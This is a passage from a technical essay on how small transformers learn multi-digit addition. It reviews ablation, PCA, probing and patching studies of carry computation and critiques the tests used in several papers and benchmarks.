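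Training differed as well. Kruthoff trained for 1,000 passes over a fixed set of about 150,000 sums, while Quirke and Barez supplied new questions throughout and deliberately included more long carries, which Kruthoff did not do. The difference between encoders and decoders probably matters less. A plain-format decoder can look back at the digits it has already written, but these are the higher digits, which reveal the carry into a column only when that column's own digits sum to 9.

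Kruthoff's five question classes could show which explanation is right. If the one-layer encoders read their own column and the next one correctly, their errors should fall almost entirely in the cascade class, which makes up 4.0 per cent of the sums. If they get no usable information from the next column and always write the base sum, they should fail on every sum with a carry, which is about two-thirds of the total. Errors spread over all five classes would suggest that the MLP is too small or too poorly trained to combine the heads' outputs.

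## Taking apart two-layer models on three- and four-digit sums

With a second layer, all six of Kruthoff's encoders learned three-digit addition perfectly. The rest of the set-up stayed the same, including the three equals signs that serve as blanks for A2, A1 and A0. The staircase patterns now appeared very early in training. From ablations and PCA, Kruthoff concluded that a separate part of the network handles each step of column addition. This is the strongest case that a small transformer has learned the school method.

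### One sum through two layers

In 127 + 235 = 362, the units column produces a carry and the tens column receives it. In the first layer, the position of the 7 attends to the 5, and the position of the 5 attends to the 7. The two tens digits and the two hundreds digits pair up in the same way at the same time. Attention copies the other digit's vector to each position, and the residual stream adds it to the position's own vector. When Kruthoff removed the part of the residual stream that bypasses the attention step, average accuracy fell to 13 per cent.

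In PCA plots of the vectors after this attention step, the leading direction separates columns that sum to 10 or more from the rest. The first MLP tightens these groups and brings out another direction, which distinguishes columns that sum to exactly 9.

The second layer does its computation at the equals signs. For A1, one head brings in information about the units column, which determines whether a carry is due. The other head and the residual stream supply the sum of the tens column. In every run, one of the two heads mattered more, and Kruthoff calls it the *decision head*. After this attention step, the vectors for A2 and A1 separate by whether the digit needs a carry. The vectors for A0, which never needs one, keep the grouping they had in the first layer.

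The final MLP then adds the 1. A1 is 6 in both 127 + 235 = 362 and 123 + 241 = 364, but the first has a base sum of 5 and a carry, while the second has a base sum of 6 and no carry. Their vectors differ before the MLP and should be close together after it. To check this, Kruthoff took sums with the same answer digit and measured how widely the similarities between their vectors ranged. The MLP shrank that range to 0.42 of its earlier size for A2, 0.13 for A1 and 0.28 for A0. Since A0 never receives a carry, the MLP must do more than add carries. It probably also merges cases such as 3 + 1 and 9 + 5, which both give the digit 4.

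### Removing the decision head and the final MLP

The best evidence comes from removing one part at a time and scoring each answer digit within each of the five carry classes. The table gives the percentage of correct digits, averaged over the six runs. A0 stayed at 96 per cent or higher throughout.

| Class | Digits due a carry | Decision head removed: A2 | A1 | Final MLP removed: A2 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
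| No carry | None | 52 | 31 | 90 | 95 |
| Carry from the tens only | A2 | 100 | 49 | 14 | 99 |
| Carry from the units only | A1 | 58 | 100 | 89 | 10 |
| Both columns make a carry | A2, A1 | 100 | 100 | 14 | 1 |
| Cascade | A2, A1 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 0 |

Without the final MLP, the network got 0 to 14 per cent of the digits right where a carry was due, and at least 89 per cent elsewhere. Kruthoff then added 1 by hand to the digits that were due a carry, which made 86 to 100 per cent of them correct. Every error at those positions was therefore a correct base sum with the carry left out.

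Nearly all the errors here were in digits that were due a carry, and those wrong digits were always one too low. This pattern doesn't fit slips to a neighbouring digit, which should make digits too high as often as too low and should affect every class. Such slips could still explain the errors of one in the multiplication network of Satariyan and colleagues.

Removing the decision head, by contrast, left every needed carry in place but also added a carry to many digits that didn't need one. Kruthoff says the network becomes unsure. The averages may mislead, though, because the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.38 across runs, compared with only 0.29 for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some runs probably added the 1 nearly every time and others hardly ever, rather than most runs adding it at random.

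The result may also depend on replacing the head's output with zero rather than another value. If zero lies on the "carry" side of the final MLP's threshold, the network will add a 1 by default. Replacing the output with its average instead would show whether the one-sided errors depend on the choice of zero.

We can learn very little from the perfect scores on cascades, for the same reason. A network that adds a 1 everywhere gets 157 + 246 = 403 right without detecting that a carry passes through the tens column, and the five classes don't single out sums such as 152 + 245, where no carry reaches the 9. So these ablations show that the final MLP adds carries and that the decision head helps suppress false ones. The evidence for how the network resolves a cascade comes from the PCA plots, where the A2 vectors for cascades group with those for other sums that need a carry.

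### How many neurons add the carry

Kruthoff selected the neurons in the final MLP, about 86 of the 128, that were more active on at least one of the four carry classes than on sums without carries. With these removed, the network got every no-carry sum right and every carry wrong, again by exactly one.

The selection rule is loose enough that it would select about 80 per cent of neurons that had nothing to do with carrying. Their average activations on the five classes would fall in a random order, so the no-carry average would be the highest only one time in five. So 86 is a poor estimate of how many neurons are needed for carrying. The effect of removing them is much more informative, and removing 86 neurons at random would be a good control.

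Kruthoff repeated the procedure on other networks, with mixed success.

| Network | Neurons removed | Correct digits where a carry was due |
|---|---|---|
| Main two-layer encoder | 86 of 128 | 0% |
| Wider MLP | 282 of 512 | 3–23% |
| Decoder | 92 of 128 | 0–27% |
| Some encoders trained on 10% of the sums | 64 of 128 | 57% |

In the last row, the network still added most of its carries after losing half of its final MLP. Either the rule missed some of the neurons involved or these networks add part of their carries elsewhere.

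### Where the pattern held and where it changed

The encoders trained on only 10 per cent of the sums, about 50,000 examples, also reached perfect accuracy. Nine times as many sums were held back, so these networks can't have relied on memory. Most had the same two-stage organisation, but in one, the first layer's attention had already brought in information from the column to the right, and the second layer's attention no longer sorted sums by whether they needed a carry. The final MLP still added the 1. Two-layer models can therefore arrange the same steps in more than one way.

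The layers' roles were less distinct when the final MLP was wider. With 1,024 neurons in that MLP, removing the whole layer made most networks worse at all kinds of sums, although Kruthoff still found about 650 neurons that mattered for carrying.

Three-layer encoders spread the decision over several heads. Removing any single head from the last two layers made no significant difference. In some runs, the two-layer pattern came back only when Kruthoff removed both the second layer's attention entirely and one of the third layer's heads. Without the final MLP, digits that were due a carry were right 15 to 21 per cent of the time, except for A1 in cascades, which was right 99 per cent of the time. That digit is always 0, because a carry always arrives at a column that sums to 9. An earlier layer could produce it by recognising the cascade, without adding anything.

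The decoder is the most interesting variation because it has to write A2 first. Its first layer stores each column's sum at the second number's digit, where attention can reach back to the first number. When the decoder reads the last units digit, the sums of the hundreds and tens columns are already stored at earlier positions. The second layer combines them with the units, so the network prepares its carries before it writes anything.

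The decoder's parts were somewhat less specialised than the encoder's. With the final MLP removed, the network still correctly predicted up to 30 per cent of the digits that needed a carry. Removing the decision head made the network add a 1 everywhere, which fits the idea that it carries by default when the head's signal is missing. Removing the other head, which supplies the current column, reduced accuracy on sums with carries to 34 per cent.

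### Why four digits matter more than three

On three-digit sums below 1000, the school method and the lookahead method are the same calculation. Only two carries matter. The carry into the tens column, c_1, is simply the make-carry of the units column, M_0, which the first layer finds. The carry into the hundreds column is

c_2 = M_1 or (N_1 and c_1)

where N_1 means that the tens column sums to 9. Since c_1 and M_0 are the same thing, working from right to left and combining the column labels directly give the same formula. A two-layer network has enough steps for it, so these sums can't show which method the network would use on longer numbers.

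A fourth digit adds a third carry:

c_3 = M_2 or (N_2 and c_2)

The school method has to settle c_2 before c_3. In the organisation that Kruthoff describes, c_2 first appears after the second layer's attention, at the position of A2. No attention step remains to take it to the position of A3. The network must instead obtain c_3 from the column labels:

c_3 = M_2 or (N_2 and M_1) or (N_2 and N_1 and M_0)

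This is lookahead. The argument could fail only if the first layer did some of the work across columns, as it did in the unusual three-digit run, but the first-layer attention in the four-digit network has the ordinary staircase pattern.

Kruthoff analysed in detail one four-digit network that reached perfect accuracy. It was trained on 15 million sums from a complete set of about 50 million, but its layer sizes imply only about 200,000 parameters. The main three-digit networks, by contrast, had more parameters than training sums. The four-digit network's perfect accuracy also rules out a two-column lookahead.

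The ablation results were even cleaner for four digits than for three. Removing the whole final MLP made every digit that needed a carry wrong, and adding 1 to those digits by hand corrected them all. One head in the second layer again acted as a decision head, attending mostly to the lower digits relevant to each carry class. This pattern is consistent with the head skipping columns that sum to 9, but a plot for the longest cascades alone would test that more directly. The carry also separated less cleanly at A3 than elsewhere, and these results come from only one run.

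For comparison, *ALTA* (2024) describes a compiler that turns hand-written programs into transformer weights, and it includes an encoder that does add in the school order. The encoder handles one column at a time, updating the carry as it goes, and needs N + 2 layers for N-digit numbers, so four-digit sums would take six layers. That isn't a proven minimum, but it gives some idea of how many layers a network needs to follow the school method step by step.

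Kruthoff's comparison with a full adder doesn't settle the question either. As von Seeler and colleagues explain, a carry-lookahead adder also starts with a half adder in every column, which shows whether the column would pass on an incoming carry. The first layer of the trained network does something similar when it separates columns that sum to 9. A pupil working from right to left doesn't need to mark those columns, because they already know the carry-in by the time they reach them.

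Kruthoff instead explains the separate group of 9s by noting that a base sum of 9 can only come from a column without a make-carry, whereas 4, for example, can come from a total of 4 or 14. The 9s also separate in the units column, where a 9 can't affect any carry, and this slightly favours Kruthoff's explanation. But an MLP uses the same weights at every position, so a distinction that helps with the tens would probably show up in the units too.

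The trained networks therefore compute the same things as the school method. They find column sums, work out where carries are due and then add the carries. But they do this for all columns at once, and with four digits they apparently don't pass a finished carry from one column to the next.

### Digits on a pentagon

The networks also store digits in a form that isn't part of column addition as taught in school. In one two-layer encoder, the vectors for A1 after the second layer's attention form a pentagon along the two leading directions. Each corner holds a pair of digits that differ by 5, such as 0 and 5 or 1 and 6, and the pairs follow in order around the pentagon. The corner therefore gives the digit modulo 5. A third direction separates digits below 5 from the others, and sums that need a carry from sums that don't.

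Kruthoff labelled the points by answer digit and found that the pentagon for sums with a carry was rotated by one corner relative to the other. This makes sense if the corners represent base sums. In 127 + 235, the tens column has a base sum of 5 and an answer digit of 6, so its point would sit at the corner for 5 but have the label 6. At this stage, the network seems to hold the base sum and the carry separately, for the final MLP to combine. Few other results in these studies so closely resemble column addition just before the carried 1 is added.

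Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a similar shape in a two-layer decoder that multiplies four-digit numbers. In its final layer, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Digits that differ by 5 occupy matching corners. Apart from scale, a digit n has the coordinates

cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)^n

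The first two give n modulo 5 and the last gives its parity, which together identify the digit. Kruthoff's network encodes whether the digit is below 5, whereas that of Bai and colleagues encodes whether it is even. In the prism, adding 1 always moves the digit by one corner and to the other pentagon, including from 9 to 0. In Kruthoff's version, adding 1 also moves it by one corner, but it crosses between the two halves only from 4 to 5 and from 9 to 0.

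Such codes are consistent with the carry hypothesis, which concerns what a network computes, not how it represents the result. But they affect how researchers should look for a base sum, because a linear probe that searches for a single direction from 0 to 9 could miss a base sum whose values are arranged around a pentagon.

### A penalty that favours simple attention

None of Kruthoff's networks had a limit on how widely they could spread their attention. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a small adder with such a limit in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the current version of the December 2025 study *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.

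Ordinary attention gives every available position at least a little weight. Draye and colleagues put an on-off gate on each connection. The gate from position i to position j opens with probability

σ(q_i · k_j)

where q_i and k_j are the query and key vectors and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adds a penalty for the expected number of open gates, so the network keeps a connection only if it helps enough with the answers.

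An ordinary network trained on the same two-digit sums for comparison spread its attention over nearly all positions, though both networks gave correct answers in the printed examples. In the penalised network, after each answer digit had received information from its own digit pair, the second layer opened a connection for the carry only when one was due. The gate controlling that connection compares only two vectors, so after the first layer these must already contain enough information to determine whether a carry is due.

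This looks like the school method, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary network uses it too. The penalty applied while the network was learning to add, so it could lead to a different method from the one an unpenalised network would find. It also favours column addition fairly directly, because each answer digit needs two connections for its own column and one more when a carry arrives, while a method that always reads every column is penalised for its connections to all of them.

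Draye and colleagues conclude that the penalty reorganises a model's computation and doesn't just remove the unimportant parts. They compared GPT-2 with a version that they had trained further under the penalty. On two language tasks, 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in both. Individual connections overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. For addition, the penalty therefore seems to select a readable method. This still shows that training can reach a school-like solution when there is a reason to prefer one.

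A circuit can also be easy to read without reflecting how the network it came from works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* tested a method that trains networks with mostly zero weights and then prunes them to small circuits for particular tasks. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95 per cent accurate on a nonsense task, in which a sentence had to end in "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. On a real task of choosing "him" or "her", pruning often produced a circuit that relied on the wrong person's name, although the full network's answers showed that it didn't use that rule. The essay attributes these failures to the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. The attention plots for two-digit addition come from whole networks, so they avoid this particular problem.

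Kruthoff's runs without weight decay offer a better comparison, since weight decay also pushes networks to be simpler. All six runs still reached perfect accuracy and seemed to find column sums, decide on carries and add them in that order. But only one of the six still got no-carry sums right after its whole final MLP was removed. In the others, Kruthoff had to pick out the carrying neurons first. Weight decay apparently made the division between the parts cleaner but wasn't the reason the networks used carries. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, remained on in these runs and may have had a similar effect.

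## Testing whether a network resolves long cascades

Kruthoff worked mostly on three-digit sums, which allow only short cascades. In a longer sum such as 55555 + 44448 = 100003, a carry from the units column passes through four columns that sum to 9 and becomes the leading 1, which a plain-format decoder has to write first.

Quirke and colleagues tested 46 networks on this task in the 2026 revision of their study. The networks are decoders with two to four layers, with a one-layer network as a baseline. They handle numbers of 5 to 15 digits in the plain format, and their training questions include extra cascades. Some only add, some only subtract, and "mixed" networks do both. Twenty-nine of the 46 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

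### What a nearly perfect score rules out

How much such a score shows depends on the length of the numbers. In five-digit sums, the longest cascade runs from the units through all four other columns, and about 45 in a million random sums contain one. A network that failed only on these would make about 45 errors in a million sums. The two-layer, five-digit networks that Quirke and colleagues list made none, so they must resolve even the longest cascades.

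For six digits, the expected number of such errors falls to 4.5, and a network with this weakness would have about a 1 per cent chance of making none. Three of the four six-digit addition networks made no errors and the fourth made two. With 10 or 15 digits, a network could fail on the longest cascades and still count as accurate.

To cover this gap, Quirke and colleagues wrote edge cases by hand and kept them out of the training data. These cases help, but a thorough test would have to cover all 105 combinations of starting column and cascade length in a 15-digit sum.

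They also sort questions into classes by how far a carry travels. For five-digit sums, they give the classes' frequencies as 5, 21, 34, 28, 11 and 2 per cent. These are the probabilities that zero, one, two, three, four or five columns make a carry from their own digits, not the frequencies of cascades. In 99999 + 99999, for example, all five columns make a carry, but no carry passes through a column whose digits sum to 9. The same mistake explains their rate of 3 in 10,000 for the deepest class of ten-digit sums, which is 0.45^10, the chance that all ten columns make a carry. The examples printed beside the frequencies are mostly garbled, but the one for the deepest class, 11111 + 88889 = 100000, is a real cascade, so the mistake may affect only the frequencies, not the tests.

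### Matching components to sub-tasks

Quirke and colleagues call each head or MLP at one token position a *node*. They described every sub-task in a form that a program could check. For example, a node that labels column 2 should attend to that column's two digits, affect only certain answer digits, and matter for only some classes of question.

The program replaced each node's output with its average and recorded which digits and classes went wrong. For heads that fitted a description, the researchers then used PCA to check whether the outputs formed three clusters, one for each value of the three-state carry. In four of the networks, they also patched activations and single connections between components.

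The first version of the study, from February 2024, gives the most detailed results for one five-digit network. Quirke and colleagues found 36 nodes that mattered, 21 heads and 15 MLPs. All were at the last nine positions that the network uses, starting with the hundreds digit of the second number. Nine heads produced clear clusters.

Three clusters are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a head that passed on a column's total would also place the 9s between the lower and higher totals. So would a head that represented make-carries and sums of 9 separately, since only three combinations of the two are possible.

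However, two of the nine heads produced two clusters rather than three, and both read the units column, where a total of 9 is never undecided because no carry comes in. A head that passed on totals would treat the units like any other column. Quirke and colleagues say they can't tell whether these two heads have two states or three, but the lookahead method predicts two.

### One cascade, token by token

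The first version maps each node of the five-digit network to a calculation. The table applies this mapping to 55555 + 44448 = 100003, where U means undecided. The network has no sign token, so it produces A5 at the equals sign.

| Token just read | Calculation on the map | Result in this sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (hundreds of second number) | Label column 2 | U | – |
| 4 (tens of second number) | Label column 1 | U | – |
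| 8 (units of second number) | Label column 0 and combine it with column 1 | Column 1 sends out a carry | – |
| = | Label columns 3 and 4 and combine all five labels | Column 4 sends out a carry | A5 = 1 |
| 1 (A5) | Base sum of column 4, plus the carry out of column 3 | 9 + 1 | A4 = 0 |
| 0 (A4) | Base sum of column 3, plus the carry out of column 2 | 9 + 1 | A3 = 0 |
| 0 (A3) | Base sum of column 2, plus the carry out of column 1 | 9 + 1 | A2 = 0 |
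| 0 (A2) | Base sum of column 1, plus the make-carry of column 0 | 9 + 1 | A1 = 0 |
| 0 (A1) | Base sum of column 0 | 3 | A0 = 3 |

The network labels columns 4 and 3 only at the equals sign, which is odd because both digits of each are available before those of column 2. A six-digit network that Quirke and colleagues mapped labels columns 2 and 1 together, then column 3, then column 0 (with column 1 a second time), and finally columns 4 and 5. The order of labelling doesn't affect the answer, as long as the network keeps the labels in column order when it combines them.

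The patching results suggest a more regular arrangement than the map does. Quirke and colleagues copied one column's stored label from another question and recorded which answer digits depended on it.

| Stored label | Answer digits that use it |
|---|---|
| Column 2 | A5, A4 |
| Column 1 | A5, A4, A3 |
| Column 0 | A5, A4, A3, A2 |

No row includes the answer digit immediately to the left of the labelled column. For instance, the label of column 1 has no effect on A2, although A2 receives the carry out of column 1. The network gets that carry by rereading column 1 just before it writes A2. It uses stored labels only for digits that a column can reach through a cascade.

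The network therefore still has the staircase that Quirke and Barez found in one-layer models, where heads read a digit's own column and the column to its right. The second layer lets the network add stored information about columns further right. Quirke and colleagues describe this directly for A2. A head works out column 1's make-carry from the digits, and the stored result matters only when the true carry differs from that make-carry. In 55555 + 44448, column 1 makes no carry by itself, so the network needs the stored result to get A2 right.

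It is plausible that the direct calculation came first in training and the correction later, because most carries come straight from the next column. A network that had learned only the direct calculation would therefore have little left to gain from learning to handle cascades.

### A connection missing from the map

The 2024 map can't be complete as drawn. All its heads are in the first layer, and Quirke and colleagues state that the network uses no heads in the second. But a first-layer head reads only the embeddings of earlier tokens. The MLP at the units digit runs after the first layer's attention, so only a second-layer head can take its result to the equals sign. The ablations show that the results from these early positions matter, so some second-layer heads must be passing them on.

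Ablation may have missed these heads because they were redundant, as it did with some heads in the later networks. The original search may also have contained an error.

One of those later networks, which adds five-digit numbers and writes a sign first, has the missing connections. Quirke and colleagues found that second-layer heads mattered when the network produced A5, A4, A3 and A2, but not A1 or A0. This is expected, because A1 needs only the make-carry of the units column, which a first-layer head can obtain from the digits, and A0 needs no carry.

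The first version also describes two hypotheses that Quirke and colleagues abandoned. In one, the network represented make-carries and sums of 9 separately and combined them using the long "or" formula for each carry. They dropped it because the network seemed to have too few nodes before the first answer digit. That isn't a strong reason, because the formula is logically equivalent to combining three-state carries, and a single MLP can perform several logical steps at once.

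In the other hypothesis, the network worked out each column's full total, including the carry from the right:

T_0 = S_0

T_i = S_i + ⌊T_{i−1}/10⌋

where S_i is the sum of the two digits in column i. Each answer digit is then T_i mod 10. This is the school method done silently, with every digit ready by the time the network reaches the equals sign. The experiments went against it, because the network still computed its base sums one at a time at the answer positions. Quirke and colleagues had found the hypothesis elegant. They later remarked that training gives the network no reason to prefer compactness, or to work out a digit before it has to write it.

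This result rules out a network that finishes the whole answer in advance. A network could still pass only the carries from right to left, but this is unlikely in the two-layer models, because only one layer is left to move carries after the first has labelled the columns.

### Combining many labels at once

Tests by Quirke and colleagues in 2026 suggest that the network resolves each carry at the position where it is about to write the digit that needs it. In the algorithm they had proposed, the network resolves the carries before writing its first digit and keeps them for later use. The component that combines the labels at each position switches abruptly between "no carry" and "carry".

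A step function applied to a weighted sum of the column labels can resolve a cascade of any length if the weights are suitable. Suppose a column's label is +1 if its digits sum to 10 or more, −1 if they sum to 8 or less, and 0 if they sum to 9, which leaves the carry undecided. Let columns 4 to 0 have the weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight exceeds the sum of the lower ones, so the highest column that isn't undecided determines the sign of the total. In 55555 + 44448, the total is 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is positive, so A5 is 1. In 55555 + 44443 = 99998, the total is −1, so A5 is 0.

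Another possible mechanism is that a head attends to the nearest decided column and copies its label. Quirke and colleagues say they haven't shown that any head selects the deciding digit in this way. The step-like response fits both mechanisms, because a network that copied the right label would still have to turn it into a carry.

Errors could help distinguish weighted labels from a head that selects the deciding column. With weighted labels, 15555 + 15555 = 31110 is as close a call as the longest cascade. Column 4 doesn't make a carry but the four below it do, so the total is −16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −1. This sum should be easy for a head that selects the deciding column, since column 4 alone determines A5. The finished networks make too few errors for this comparison, but partly trained networks, or networks with noise added to their activations, would make enough.

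Under either mechanism, the calculation differs from the school method in two ways besides the order of its output. These networks have to label a column before the carry into it has been worked out, whereas a pupil working from the right already has that carry. They also don't appear to reuse carries they have resolved. After working out the carries for A5, a two-layer network could in principle keep some of them for the next digits, but the nodes at each answer position affect only the digit written there, so the network repeats much of the work for each digit.

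The minimum set of sub-tasks for exact addition is base sums and three-state carries, but some networks also compute ordinary make-carries. Some networks use two heads for each base sum, while others use one.

### How much of the network the account covers

Quirke and colleagues found the same sub-tasks in all 27 accurate networks that add, including those that also subtract. (The other two of the 29 accurate networks presumably only subtract.) The positions and heads vary between networks, but each network has nodes that fit the sub-task descriptions for every column.

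Some of this agreement was unavoidable because the first digit in the plain format can depend on every column, so almost any accurate network will contain nodes that attend to the right digits and affect the right answers. The clusters and the patching are stronger evidence, but the patching covers only four networks.

In another test, Quirke and colleagues ablated every node except those named in their account. The network retained 0.94 of its accuracy with the remaining 48 of 152 nodes, and 0.00 with a random set of 48.

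The comparison with random nodes is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly any network would score close to zero with 48 nodes chosen at random. The total of 152 nodes fits a two-layer network that adds five-digit numbers and writes a sign, with three heads and an MLP in each layer at each of 19 positions. In such a network, 52 of the nodes can't affect the answer. They are the second-layer nodes at the eleven positions before the equals sign, whose output no later component reads, and all eight nodes at the final digit. About a third of a random set would be these nodes. Each useful node would have less than a one-in-three chance of being in the set, so if a sum depended on eight particular nodes, the chance of keeping them all would be about 1 in 10,000. A fairer comparison would keep the 48 nodes with the largest individual ablation effects, whatever their labels.

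It is also hard to tell from the score of 0.94 whether the 48 nodes resolve long cascades. A two-column lookahead would get 98.65 per cent of random five-digit sums right, so if the test used random sums, the nodes could reach 0.94 without resolving any long cascades. Separate scores for each cascade length would settle whether they do.

Under a harsher form of ablation, the same 48 nodes kept only 62 per cent of the accuracy, so at least some of the other 104 nodes matter. Some may supply a steady background signal that the rest of the network needs, and others may perform part of the computation that the account attributes to different nodes. The intact network makes almost no errors, so even a 6 per cent loss leaves much unexplained.

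Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four networks in detail and relied on single random starts. More runs would take fairly little computing time, since training one of the 5-, 6- or 10-digit networks took at most 35 minutes on one modest graphics processor. Small changes in training also altered which nodes did which job, so researchers can't simply apply a map of one network to another.

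### Borrowing in networks that also subtract

Subtraction can cascade too. Computing 100000 − 000001 = 099999 requires borrowing through a row of zeros. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit, and doesn't if the upper digit is larger. If the digits are equal, it borrows only if the column to its right does. Quirke and colleagues label each column with one of these three states, as they do for carries, and the labels combine by the same rule.

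The sign makes subtraction harder in one respect, because the networks write it first. The answer is negative exactly when a borrow comes out of the highest column, so the networks have to resolve the longest possible chain of borrows before they write any digit. When the answer is negative, as in 10009 − 20000 = −9991, the two numbers swap roles, which also reverses the conditions for borrowing.

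Quirke and colleagues tested whether a network could reuse what it had learned about addition. They copied the weights of an accurate addition network into a larger untrained one, then trained the larger network on 80 per cent subtraction and 20 per cent addition. In one example, the trained network used 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the addition network.

| Question type | Nodes used | Of the 48 copied nodes |
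|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 (88%) |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 (83%) |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 (60%) |

Many of the copied nodes ended up serving two or all three types. For example, the nodes that had computed base sums now also supplied the differences between digits. Other heads attended to the operator and the sign, and Quirke and colleagues believe that the MLPs use this information to choose the right result. They haven't worked out the whole procedure and don't claim to fully understand the mixed networks.

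Some of this reuse has little to do with carrying. A head that brings the two digits of column 2 together is useful for both addition and subtraction. Even the heads that match the description of a three-state carry could be useful for both operations mainly because they supply the digits.

Copying the weights also wasn't necessary for six-digit numbers. A mixed network trained from random weights made one addition error and no subtraction errors in a million questions of each kind. The difference was larger with ten digits. A network trained from random weights made 2 addition errors and 295 subtraction errors, while one that started from an addition network made 6 and 7. The second network also had fewer heads and trained for fewer steps. These are single runs, so the difference could be partly luck.

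Quirke and colleagues also tried to preserve the copied parts by resetting them every 100 training steps. When they reset just the heads, the network made only 3 addition errors and 8 subtraction errors in a million. When they reset the MLPs too, the errors rose to 17 and 3,120. The second network had one fewer head in each layer, so the two aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the results fit a division of labour in which the heads mostly bring digits and labels together and the MLPs do the arithmetic, which has to change when the network learns to borrow.

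## Checking that the signal found is the carry and that the network uses it

The accounts of two-layer networks depend on correctly identifying certain internal signals as carries. Probes, ablations and patches can all seem to confirm a wrong identification. Researchers will miss most of these mistakes unless they choose test questions to expose them.

### Probes that do the addition themselves

The carry into column i is 1 exactly when the digits to its right, read as two ordinary numbers, add up to at least 10^i:

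Σ_{j<i} 10^j (D_j + D'_j) ≥ 10^i

A linear probe can work out a carry itself, cascades included, from any vector in which the lower digits are easy to read, so a perfect probe score on such a vector is no evidence that the network has computed the carry. In 157 + 246, for example, the carry into column 2 is 1 because 57 + 46 is at least 100. A linear probe can make this check because it computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. For a make-carry, it needs only the average of two digit embeddings, which is roughly what a head in a staircase pattern provides.

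A better test removes what the probe found and checks whether the answers suffer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a version for networks that read sequences of brackets. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the probe's directions, the intervention replaces a vector h with

h' = h − UUᵀh

and the control removes the same number of random directions. In an adder, the only errors should be missing carries.

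Patching is a stricter test still, and a signal that a probe can decode may fail it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B, a pretrained language model, while it wrote out its working for sums. Probes decoded the carries into and out of each column about equally well in every layer. Dalton then paired sums with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that only that column's answer digit should change. For example, if a column sums to 6, an incoming carry makes it 7 without producing a carry into the next column.

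Copying the layer 27 activations of the eight tokens just before that column's calculation produced the predicted answer in none of 64 pairs. Dalton also tried distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions to swap so that the answers change as the hypothesis predicts. It succeeded in 1 of 64 pairs at one stage of the model's training and in 8 of 64 at another.

Dalton is right not to conclude that the model makes no use of its carries. The swap may have been in the wrong place, or the model may spread the carry over more positions than the swap covered. Although a successful patch is good evidence that a model uses the carry, a failed one is mostly evidence that the model doesn't use it at the location tested.

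### Telling the carry from the tens digit

*MIB* tests a specific hypothesis about two-digit sums: the network computes a carry from the units digits and adds it to the two tens digits. Each test takes the supposed carry from one question, the donor, and swaps it into the network's run on another, the base. The score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. For N pairs of a base b and a donor d,

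IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network(b, d) = hypothesis(b, d)]

Here network(b, d) is the network's answer after the swap, and hypothesis(b, d) is the answer the hypothesis predicts after the same swap. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the donor, the donor has no carry, so the answer should fall from 42 to 32.

A high score is stronger evidence with some pairs than with others. The base in the table is always 17 + 25 = 42. The table gives the answer we should see if the swapped vector holds the carry, the tens digit of the answer, or the total of the units column.

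| Donor | What differs from the base | Carry | Tens digit | Units total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 24 = 45 | Carry, but not the tens digit | 32 | 42 | 35 |
| 37 + 25 = 62 | Tens digit, but not the carry | 42 | 62 | 42 |
| 11 + 21 = 32 | Carry and tens digit | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 19 + 25 = 44 | Units total only | 42 | 42 | 44 |

A vector that holds the carry matches the hypothesis on all four pairs, for an IIA of 1. A vector that holds either the tens digit or the units total matches it on two, for an IIA of 0.5. A vector that the network ignores also gets 0.5, because the answer stays at 42. If the third pair were the only test, however, vectors holding the carry, the tens digit or the units total would all score 1.

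Half of the pairs in *MIB* resemble that third pair. One has 17 + 75 = 92 as its base and 11 + 71 = 82 as its donor. Both questions have the same tens digits, so the tens digit of the answer drops by one exactly when the carry disappears. The main text says these pairs leave the carry unchanged, which is evidently a mistake. On such pairs, swaps in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 appeared to move the carry. The paper's appendix says the signal there is probably the tens digit of the answer rather than the carry, because the same method failed completely on the other half, which are random pairs.

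The benchmark's headline scores are hard to interpret because they average over two halves, random pairs and carry-changing pairs. A swap with no effect gets about half of the random pairs right and none of the carry-changing ones, so the floor is about 25 per cent. A vector that held only the tens digit would get all of the carry-changing pairs right and about a tenth of the random ones, for an average of about 55 per cent. DAS averaged 54 per cent across Llama's layers and reached 65 in the best one. Even a score of 65 could come from getting all of the carry-changing pairs right and 30 per cent of the random ones, which are the only pairs that can distinguish the carry from the tens digit.

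In longer sums, researchers also need to distinguish a resolved carry from a make-carry. Suppose the base is 152 + 245 = 397 and the donor is 157 + 146 = 303. The tens digits add to 9 in both sums, but only the donor's tens column receives a carry. If the swapped vector holds the resolved carry into the hundreds, the answer becomes 497. If it holds the answer's hundreds digit or the make-carry of the tens, the answer stays at 397, because both are the same in the two sums. If it holds the make-carry of the units and the rest of the network responds correctly, the answer becomes 407.

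Matching the pairs on everything except the carry, as Satariyan and colleagues did for column sums in multiplication, reduces accidental changes but can create a confound. In the *MIB* pairs, for example, fixing the tens digits ties the carry to the answer. A sound test therefore needs some pairs that hold the rival quantity fixed and others that change only that quantity.

### A search that doesn't need labelled pairs

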